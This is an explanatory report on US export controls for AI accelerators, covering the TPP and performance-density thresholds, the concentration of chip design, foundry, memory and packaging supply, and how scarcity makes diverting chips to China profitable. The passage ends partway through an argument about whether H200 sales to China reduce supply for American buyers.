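# The concentration of AI chip supply and the difficulty of policing scarce, valuable accelerators

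## What are AI accelerators, and which of them may not be freely sold?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence models require. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which descend from chips for video games. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to send the more powerful accelerators to China, and for most of that time officials have refused applications by default. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and AI companies want more of them than they can get. The restrictions, high prices and shortage have led to an illicit trade, and to a long argument about whether any government can stop it.

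### From one chip to a cluster

An AI model is largely a very big collection of numbers. Running it means multiplying and adding those numbers in huge batches, and most of the calculations in a batch do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, each repeating a step called multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each number can be stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 binary digits (bits), with fewer bits giving less precision. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the operations a chip can do per second.

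Training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. A job that occupies 100,000 chips for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years. Companies therefore join chips into clusters, in which each chip does a share of the work and constantly passes results to the others. The speed of the links between chips and the speed of the memory that feeds them matter almost as much as the speed of the chips themselves. Running or adapting a finished model takes much less hardware, often only a few machines, so a buyer with a few dozen illicit chips can do useful work but can't train a frontier model.

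The smallest form in which accelerators are sold is a card that slots into an ordinary server. For serious AI work, the most common unit in recent years has been a server with eight accelerators on one board. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000 at release, according to Epoch AI, so the eight chips alone would cost about $272,000. Newer systems come as whole racks. One of Nvidia's joins 72 Blackwell-generation chips in a single liquid-cooled cabinet. Cards are easier to smuggle than racks, since a card fits in hand luggage and a full rack weighs more than a tonne. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so even a modest cluster needs a proper data centre.

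### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing capacity, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

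The measure is based on specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. Two chips with the same peak rate can perform differently on a real task if one has faster memory or better links. The shipment counts are also estimates, and most have a 90 per cent confidence interval whose upper bound is about twice the lower bound. They are precise enough for the questions here, which mostly depend on whether a quantity is in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands.

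### How an American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code, which for advanced accelerators is 3A090. Before sending a controlled item to a destination or buyer that the rules cover, an exporter must apply for a licence for that particular transaction. BIS also publishes how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each request.

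Whether an accelerator needs a licence depends largely on where it is going. BIS sorts countries into groups, and three of them matter for accelerators: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). China, including Hong Kong, is in D:5, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Sales also need a licence, wherever the chips are delivered, if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm, for example. BIS reminded exporters of this rule in May 2026. Beijing objected, but Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers saw the document as more a clarification than a new curb.

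BIS also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of individual companies and institutions. In October 2023, for example, it added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all. The list has grown in bursts since then. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, counts 143 additions during 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

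Unlike most trade rules, these still apply after a product has crossed the border. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers from one holder to another within a foreign country. A reseller in Malaysia who bought a server lawfully may therefore still need an American licence to pass it on. The rules also cover goods that have never been in the United States, if they were made with American technology. This matters a great deal for accelerators, because one foreign company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. In June 2026, as Miller & Chevalier recount, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that its German subsidiaries had produced with American technology and supplied to the Chinese company Huawei.

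Control continues after the first sale because otherwise any company in an unrestricted country could buy chips and forward them. But this also leaves BIS responsible for goods held by people it has never dealt with, in places where it has few staff.

### Which chips count

Whether BIS controls a chip depends mainly on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The text of entry 3A090, as it stands in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it as

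TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. It is multiplied by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already counts each step twice, so it only needs to be multiplied by 8, which gives roughly 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Nvidia's brochures also list a figure twice as high, which relies on a shortcut that skips zeros, but BIS disregards it. The H100's score is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800, which is about 0.3 of an H100-equivalent.

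A second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it in 2023. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that the aim was to stop buyers from getting the same combined power from a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal pieces and sold each as a separate product, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800. But each piece would have the same density as the whole chip, which is 15,800 divided by 814 square millimetres, or about 19. That is far above the limit of 5.92, so all four would need a licence.

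| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip that meets any one row is on the list, with an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards. These are exempt below 4,800 and may qualify for a lighter procedure above it. Entry 3A090 also covers fast stacked memory sold separately. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list the performance thresholds among the changes BIS made in November 2026.

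Chipmakers have a reason to design products that fall just under any fixed limit. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both slightly below the limits in the table. Nvidia reduced the chip's computing speed but kept its memory and links fast, which the formula doesn't include.

### Four years of rules

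The October 2022 rule was the first to cover advanced accelerators as a class. It required a licence for chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips, and for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products with slower links. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by replacing the old criteria with the simpler paragraphs a and b, including the density test (Federal Register, 2023).

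The H20 was the next product to fall below the export-control threshold. According to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), US officials told the company on April 9, 2025 that it now needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected the change to cost it $5.5 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, and the restriction also covered AMD's comparable MI308. The government partly eased the restriction later that year.

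In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into three tiers of access to accelerators. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 BIS loosened its controls, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power and better memory, qualifies, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. The change covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from third countries and for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

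The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, meaning it is in force while the agency takes comments. It extended licensing requirements to some foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers and to chip shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

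### What the government says the controls are for

The official justification has always been military. BIS (2022) said China was mobilising "vast resources" to modernise its defences and pursuing a strategy of fusing civilian and military development. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gave the same reason. The November 2026 rule is more specific about AI, and lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation among the dangers. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, on the ground that these do not pose the same threat.

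The controls also have a broader aim. In the January 2026 rule, BIS wrote of maintaining American "technological superiority" and leadership in AI, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the whole policy since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, civilian as well as military. The two aims call for different standards of success. China's total computing capacity can stay well below America's even if some chips get through, but it is much harder to keep a weapons laboratory from getting a few hundred chips, and even a small number getting through could defeat that aim.

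### Smuggling, licensed sale and remote access

A news report that a Chinese company "has" American chips can describe different situations. Carrying an eight-chip server into China without the required licence is smuggling. Smuggling is one form of diversion, which means moving a chip from its declared buyer, place or use to one that the rules do not permit. A server that stays in Malaysia but ends up with a Chinese firm's unlicensed subsidiary has also been diverted.

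An exporter with a licence can lawfully sell a server containing H200s to China. A photograph of controlled chips in a Chinese data centre is therefore weak evidence of an illegal sale unless one knows the model and the date of purchase. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 there until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025.

With remote access, a company in China rents time on a server elsewhere over a network, usually from a cloud provider, and gets the computing power without the hardware. For years BIS did not regard this as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS took that position in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and repeated it in 2014. It concludes that until November 2026 the controls did not bar data centres from renting computing power to places where the chips could not go without a licence.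 The status of earlier rental arrangements is less settled than that suggests, because BIS also made assertions about it in the new rule that Morrison Foerster's lawyers call contestable.

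## Why do so few companies supply the world's AI chips?

Several companies work on an accelerator before it reaches a data centre. One designs the processor, and another manufactures it using machines built by a third. Memory makers supply the memory chips, a packaging plant joins them to the processor, and a server builder installs the result in a server. The United States can control chips made in Taiwan partly because these companies are few and most rely on American technology. Epoch AI notes that output grows only as fast as the slowest step, so a newcomer who masters one step still has to secure capacity at all the others.

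### Who designs the chips

Most chip designers own no factories. They design a circuit with many billions of transistors and pay a foundry to make it. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025. About half were Nvidia's, and these provided over 66 per cent of the combined computing capacity.

Shares of a single quarter's shipments look much the same. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these quantities for the last quarter of 2025:

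| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5 | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100 | 4,814 |

The total of the last column is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of how concentrated a market is:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

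where each s is one company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Chip design scores about 4,800, close to the 5,000 of a market split equally between two companies. The American antitrust agencies' merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The table leaves out some smaller designers, such as China's Cambricon. It also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI says these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. If the missing chips added 5 per cent to the total, the index would be about 4,400.

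In 2025 commentators often put Nvidia's share much higher, at 80 to 95 per cent. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, an online guide to the industry, gives 80 to 92 per cent. Much of the gap comes from what people count. Google and Amazon long kept their chips for their own data centres, so counts of chips sold on the open market exclude them. Without those two companies, Nvidia's share in the table rises to 89 per cent. Measuring spending instead of capacity also raises Nvidia's share, because it charges more for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 imply that Nvidia supplied 61 per cent of new capacity and received 77 per cent of the spending. The higher figures describe the options for a company that wants to buy chips outright, but the lower ones are a better guide to how much computing power exists outside Nvidia's products.

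### Why Nvidia leads

Nvidia's oldest advantage is software. In 2007 it released CUDA, a free set of tools for writing programs that run on its GPUs. It has since added libraries of routines for the operations that AI models use most, and its engineers tune these routines for each new chip. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that calls Nvidia's routines, and few write CUDA code themselves. PyTorch also runs on AMD's and Google's chips, but each rival has to supply its own version of every routine, and when one is slow or missing, the developer has to work out why.

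Published research still leans heavily on Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts citations of chips in open research papers. Citations of AMD's accelerators nearly doubled in a year, from 251 to 472, and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213. Both were still behind Apple's consumer computers, at 998, and Nvidia remained the default. Citations of TPUs fell 7 per cent. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, found that as of May 2026 many of the top American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while TPUs were mostly confined to Google and a few others.

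Both counts rely on what developers disclose, and the largest buyers disclose little. Those buyers also have the least reason to worry about CUDA, because rewriting software is largely a fixed cost. A company spending $10 billion on chips could pay a hundred engineers $1 million each to adapt its code, which would add 1 per cent to the bill. A start-up with a few dozen chips can't do that. An expert quoted in Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* called software Google's biggest challenge. That is probably right for small customers, but the largest seem able to absorb the cost.

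Nvidia's links between chips are harder to copy. In a large cluster, slow links leave expensive processors idle, waiting for one another's results. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, lets the 72 chips in one of its racks exchange data more than ten times as fast as they could over the network between racks. Nvidia also owns much of the technology for that network, having bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. A rival chip that does arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's can therefore still be slower on a large job.

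Nvidia increasingly sells all this as one product. A customer can order a rack that contains accelerators, the ordinary processors that direct them, switches and cabling, with software that Nvidia has tested on that combination. AMD, which had mostly sold accelerators for other companies to build into servers, announced a comparable rack, Helios, in 2025.

Nvidia's money also helps it reserve supply. Factories for chips and memory take years to build, so their owners like to sell output well in advance, and a designer with large, reliable sales can commit to buying more of it. Broadcom, an American company that helps others design chips, said in 2026 that it had already secured enough supply to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Nvidia reserves capacity in the same way for a larger business,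 and a small company, even one with an excellent design, has to make do with whatever capacity remains.

### The alternatives

Google's TPU is the only alternative to Nvidia on a comparable scale. Google decides how the chip should work, and Broadcom turns that into a detailed design that TSMC can manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that a seventh-generation TPU costs Google about $11,700, or $5,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B200 sells for about $37,000, or $14,600 per H100-equivalent. This comparison makes the TPU look cheaper than it is, since Google also pays its own designers and an outside customer would have to pay Google's profit margin. But the gap is wide enough to explain why large AI companies have worked on switching.

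Google recently began selling TPUs to other companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis says the TPU has a large advantage in performance relative to total cost, and estimates the AI company Anthropic's demand at 1 million chips or more. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, reported high-volume deliveries to both Anthropic and Google by the third quarter of the company's 2026 financial year. In October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Anthropic's filing for its share sale tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs, according to Parekh (2026) in *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*.

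Other companies have done the same. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeno. Six custom-chip customers accounted for most of a 221 per cent rise in Broadcom's AI revenue, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*. So more companies are designing accelerators, but several depend on Broadcom to do it. Google has begun to use Taiwan's MediaTek as well. Amazon develops its Trainium chips in its own Annapurna Labs, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Marvell and Alchip among the outside firms that help.

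Amazon's output is hard to estimate. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of Amazon's own statements about volume (*Changelog*, 2026). AMD is the supplier most similar to Nvidia, because it sells general-purpose accelerators to anyone who may lawfully buy them, but most have gone to Meta and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026). AMD's business was growing quickly in August 2026, but Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, doubted that it was taking any share of AI systems from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, which American controls have cut off from TSMC, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

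### Is design becoming less concentrated?

AI chip supply did not become less concentrated in 2024 or 2025. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates put the Herfindahl index at about 4,250 in the first quarter of 2024 and 4,280 in the third quarter of 2025. Those estimates predate the cut to Amazon's figures. If the cut applies evenly to every quarter, the index rises to roughly 4,500 for the first quarter of 2024 and 4,600 for the third quarter of 2025, compared with 4,800 for the fourth quarter of 2025. Given the errors in the estimates, these differences are too small to prove that concentration rose, but they don't suggest that it fell.

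Google's share of new capacity rose from about 14 per cent to 22 per cent over those two years, while Nvidia's stayed at around 65 per cent. Google's gain came almost entirely from the smaller designers, whose combined share fell from 22 per cent to 13 per cent. Each of these designers, except perhaps Amazon in some quarters, shipped more computing capacity at the end of the period than at the start, but the market grew faster.

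Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing capacity grew faster, doubling to about two million H100-equivalents, because the newer models are more powerful. That is also about twice the capacity Google received in the last quarter of 2025.

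But total shipments have been growing as well. The capacity that designers sell each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that trend held for the three quarters after the end of 2025, total shipments in the third quarter of 2026 would have been

4.5 million × 2.5^0.75 ≈ 9 million H100-equivalents

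Two million is 22 per cent of that, the same share Google had at the end of 2025, so the doubling may only have kept Google's share steady.

Google's true share was higher if the market grew more slowly than the trend, and there are signs that it did. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a slowdown, though it is not statistically significant, and suggests that a lull between chip generations may explain it. Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, its newest generation, by the end of July. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that the five largest cloud operators spent 26.8 cents of each dollar of capital investment on Nvidia's products in the June quarter, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Capital investment includes land, buildings and power equipment, so rival chips may not explain all of the fall. Concentration may well have dipped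 in mid-2026, but a dip just before Nvidia's next product reaches customers is weak evidence of a lasting change.

Even a large shift towards Google would leave the market concentrated. Google plans to make up to 15 million chips by 2028, which would put it in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments, according to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026). If the two companies each had 45 per cent of the market, the index would still be above 4,000. Buyers would have a real second choice, but a government would still have only two big designers to deal with.

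### The machines and the foundry

Manufacturing is even more concentrated. To make a chip, a factory projects patterns of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, then etches away material along the lines. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which both air and glass absorb, so they must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by vaporising tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second.

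Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon compete with it in older kinds of lithography but never brought an EUV machine to market. Development took decades, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML in 2012 to speed it up. ASML also relies on specialists such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, so a newcomer would have to reproduce the suppliers' skills as well as ASML's own. The Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell EUV machines to China, which is one of the main obstacles to a Chinese accelerator industry.

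Owning the machines isn't enough to make a leading foundry. Samsung and Intel have them too, yet nearly all the world's leading accelerators come from TSMC, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. One reason is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple textbook model gives it as

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. The H100's processor covers 8.14 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 44 per cent of such chips would be perfect. With 0.3 defects, only 9 per cent would be. These defect rates are illustrative, and designers rescue many flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts. But the formula shows why large chips punish a foundry that is even slightly behind. A phone chip of one square centimetre would have a yield of 90 per cent in the first case and a tolerable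 74 per cent in the second.

TSMC lowers its defect rates by studying what goes wrong in the enormous number of chips it makes, and its low defect rates attract more orders, which give it more chips to study. Customers are also slow to leave because each foundry has its own rules for laying out a circuit, so moving a design to another one means redoing much of the work and paying for new tests. Samsung and Intel also sell chips of their own design, which TSMC does not, and a designer may hesitate to hand its plans to a competitor.

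Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, although it is investing heavily in Arizona and also in Japan and Germany. Supply is therefore concentrated in one place as well as in one company, and the new plants will reduce only the dependence on Taiwan.

### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Thousands of tiny vertical wires run through each stack, so data moves much faster than it could from ordinary memory elsewhere on the board. According to Epoch AI, HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. A market with only three suppliers scores at least 3,333 on the Herfindahl index, even if their shares are equal.

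These three companies are also the main survivors of the ordinary memory business, where repeated price collapses bankrupted other makers or drove them out. They already had the factories and the experience when demand for HBM rose sharply. Stacking makes the work harder, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99 per cent chance of being sound after assembly, 89 per cent of stacks will work. At 95 per cent per layer, the figure drops to 54 per cent. The maker then has to pass the chip designer's own tests, and do so again for each new generation of memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

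The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which mounts them beside the processor on a thin base of silicon carrying very fine wiring. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Other companies can do advanced packaging, including Intel, Samsung, the Taiwanese firm ASE and the American firm Amkor. TSMC has an advantage because it already has the processors and its engineers developed the packaging and the manufacturing together. Designers are also reluctant to try an unproven supplier, because a packaging firm that damages one part may have to throw away a finished processor and several stacks of memory with it.

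Packaging and memory have both run short during the AI boom. During these shortages, TSMC and the three memory makers in effect decide how many accelerators each designer can sell.

### Server assembly

Many more companies build servers, because the work takes skill but not a $20 billion factory or twenty years of research. Large Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble machines for cloud companies and for other brands. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro of the United States, and Lenovo of China, sell servers under their own names. For an eight-chip server, Nvidia can supply a finished board with the accelerators already connected. The server builder adds ordinary processors, storage, power supplies, cooling and a case.

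The newest racks are somewhat harder to supply than older machines, which favours large firms. They need liquid cooling and far more power, and the builder must finance very expensive parts while it waits for payment. But a customer who dislikes one server builder can still get the same Nvidia chips from another.

The server-building stage matters for enforcement because the number of companies handling a chip starts to grow there. TSMC makes the processors for a few designers, which sell largely to big, well-known businesses. But server builders may sell to distributors, who sell to resellers, who sell to companies that neither Nvidia nor TSMC has dealt with.

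### Who buys the chips, and where they go

The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It also reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers bring in about half of the company's data-centre revenue. This gives the big cloud companies some bargaining power with Nvidia, and they are also best able to pay for their own chips. All five except Oracle both buy Nvidia's chips and design their own.

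A small buyer, such as a company that orders a hundred servers, cannot design its own chips, has little influence over Nvidia and may have to wait behind customers who order a hundred thousand. It is also more likely to buy through a reseller.

Most of the chips end up in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI computing capacity since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The estimates draw on customs records, so they show where chips are, not who owns them. Chips in an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share here but towards the company's share in the ownership figures.

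Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents as 5 per cent of the total, which implies a world stock of around 20 million. The five cloud companies' 71 per cent would be about 14 million, most of it in large data centres whose owners have a great deal to lose from an export violation. Everyone else held about 6 million. Some of that belonged to other large, visible companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI, and some was lawfully in China. The rest was spread among smaller cloud firms, businesses, universities and governments around the world.

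## Why are the chips scarce, and what makes diverting them pay?

A diverted accelerator can sell for more than its legal price because chips are scarce worldwide and export controls bar some buyers entirely. The shortage was still severe for most of 2026. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that customers wanted more than the company could supply and called the year's growth "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

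### Which parts are short

Packaging and memory limited AI chip output in 2025 more than processors did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By 2026, advanced wafers were also in short supply. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC could not meet demand for CoWoS packaging or for its two newest manufacturing processes, 3nm and 2nm.

In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, collects much of what suppliers have said about the shortage. Wei estimated in November 2025 that customers wanted three times as many 3nm wafers as TSMC could make. All three big memory makers said their HBM for 2026 was sold out, and Micron expected to meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory of all kinds.

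HBM takes up more factory space per bit than ordinary memory, so memory makers can't switch to it without cutting supplies for phones and PCs, and they have already done a good deal of this. To free memory for accelerators, Nvidia has reportedly dropped its plans for new gaming chips in 2026, and IFP says the company was expected to make up to 40 per cent fewer of some existing ones.

### Why new capacity doesn't end the shortage

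TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity, from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that the packaging machines alone take at least seven to nine months to arrive. Wafer and memory production takes longer to expand than packaging, because a new plant needs a very clean building, hundreds of specialised machines, and then months of adjustment before most of the chips work.

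SK Hynix and Micron are building memory plants, but IFP does not expect the plants to begin mass production before 2027. Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity by nearly half during 2026, but it has only about a fifth of the market, so this would add roughly 10 per cent to world supply. Memory makers also have reason to be cautious about expanding, because they had to cut production in 2022 and 2023 after prices collapsed, and prices could fall again before a new plant opens.

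Supply has still grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but the largest buyers want to grow faster. Google has said that its computing capacity must double every six months, or fourfold a year. If a company starts with all the chips it wants, and its needs then grow fourfold a year while its supply grows 2.5-fold, it will have 63 per cent of what it wants after one year and 39 per cent after two. Google's target is only a plan, and budgets eventually limit any company's growth, but buyers with plans like this will absorb a lot of new capacity.

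Supply growth has also slowed since 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and supply grew roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of that growth probably came from taking over factory space that had served other products, and less of that space is left. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates IFP cites, expects AI to use about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3nm wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. After that, growth will depend on new plants and better chips.

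### Rationing

TSMC has more buyers than it can supply, and it seems to respond mostly by holding prices down and choosing whom to serve, rather than raising prices until enough buyers give up. Some customers have reportedly offered it twice the normal price for wafers, while it was considering a 20 per cent increase for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

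Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's expected packaging output for 2026. Google reportedly asked for more than TSMC could supply. In September, Chen found that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's allocation, although Amazon had won a larger share of 3nm wafers.

Nvidia then has to ration its chips. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027, and said the company would still fall short of demand. Nvidia could presumably charge more, but it depends on the same few cloud companies every year, and one that felt overcharged in 2026 could order more TPUs in 2027.

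Low official prices leave a profit for anyone who can get chips and resell them. If Nvidia charges $37,000 for a chip and a company further back in the queue would pay $50,000, a buyer near the front can make up to $13,000 by reselling it. Export controls add buyers who have no place in the queue, some of whom are well funded.

### What the chips cost

Large buyers negotiate in private, so published prices are rough. Epoch AI uses an average price of $25,000 for an H100 or H200 and $12,000 for an H20. IFP reports that the H200 was offered to Chinese buyers for about $27,000 in early 2026, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 from online sellers in the United States. A big cloud company may well pay less than either price.

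There was no shortage of these older chips to buy. Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and it had about 700,000 unsold H200s in stock. Yet the median rent for an H200 in the cloud rose over 2025, from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00. At $4.00, an H200 rented out constantly earns about $35,000 a year before electricity and other costs, more than its purchase price. The most likely reason customers rented H200s but didn't buy them is that data centres were short of space and power, and a Blackwell chip does more computing per unit of space and power.

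Used servers mostly change hands in private deals, so rents are the best public guide to what an older chip is worth. In 2026 they gave mixed signals. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster that spring to buying drugs. By the end of November the rental market seemed to be easing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by nearly 30 per cent and that Anthropic had handed some chips back. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some start-ups had rented too much. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents and the prices AI companies charge for their models' output had moved in opposite directions over the year, although investors treat both as measures of demand.

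Companies placed orders many months ago for the chips now reaching data centres, so easier renting does not show that factories have caught up with demand. A surplus would not clearly hurt smugglers, because although other buyers would pay less for chips, more owners would have servers they wanted to get rid of.

### Do chips for China come at America's expense?

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires exporters to certify that a sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. IFP argues that newly made H200s are very unlikely to meet this condition, because they need the same scarce inputs as chips for American buyers, who would almost certainly get those inputs otherwise.

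The argument is easiest to follow for memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight stacks of the same type, so 100,000 H200s take the memory of 75,000 B200s. IFP's figures imply that a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200. The computing power that American buyers lose for each unit China gains is therefore

(6 ÷ 8) × 2.3 ≈ 1.7

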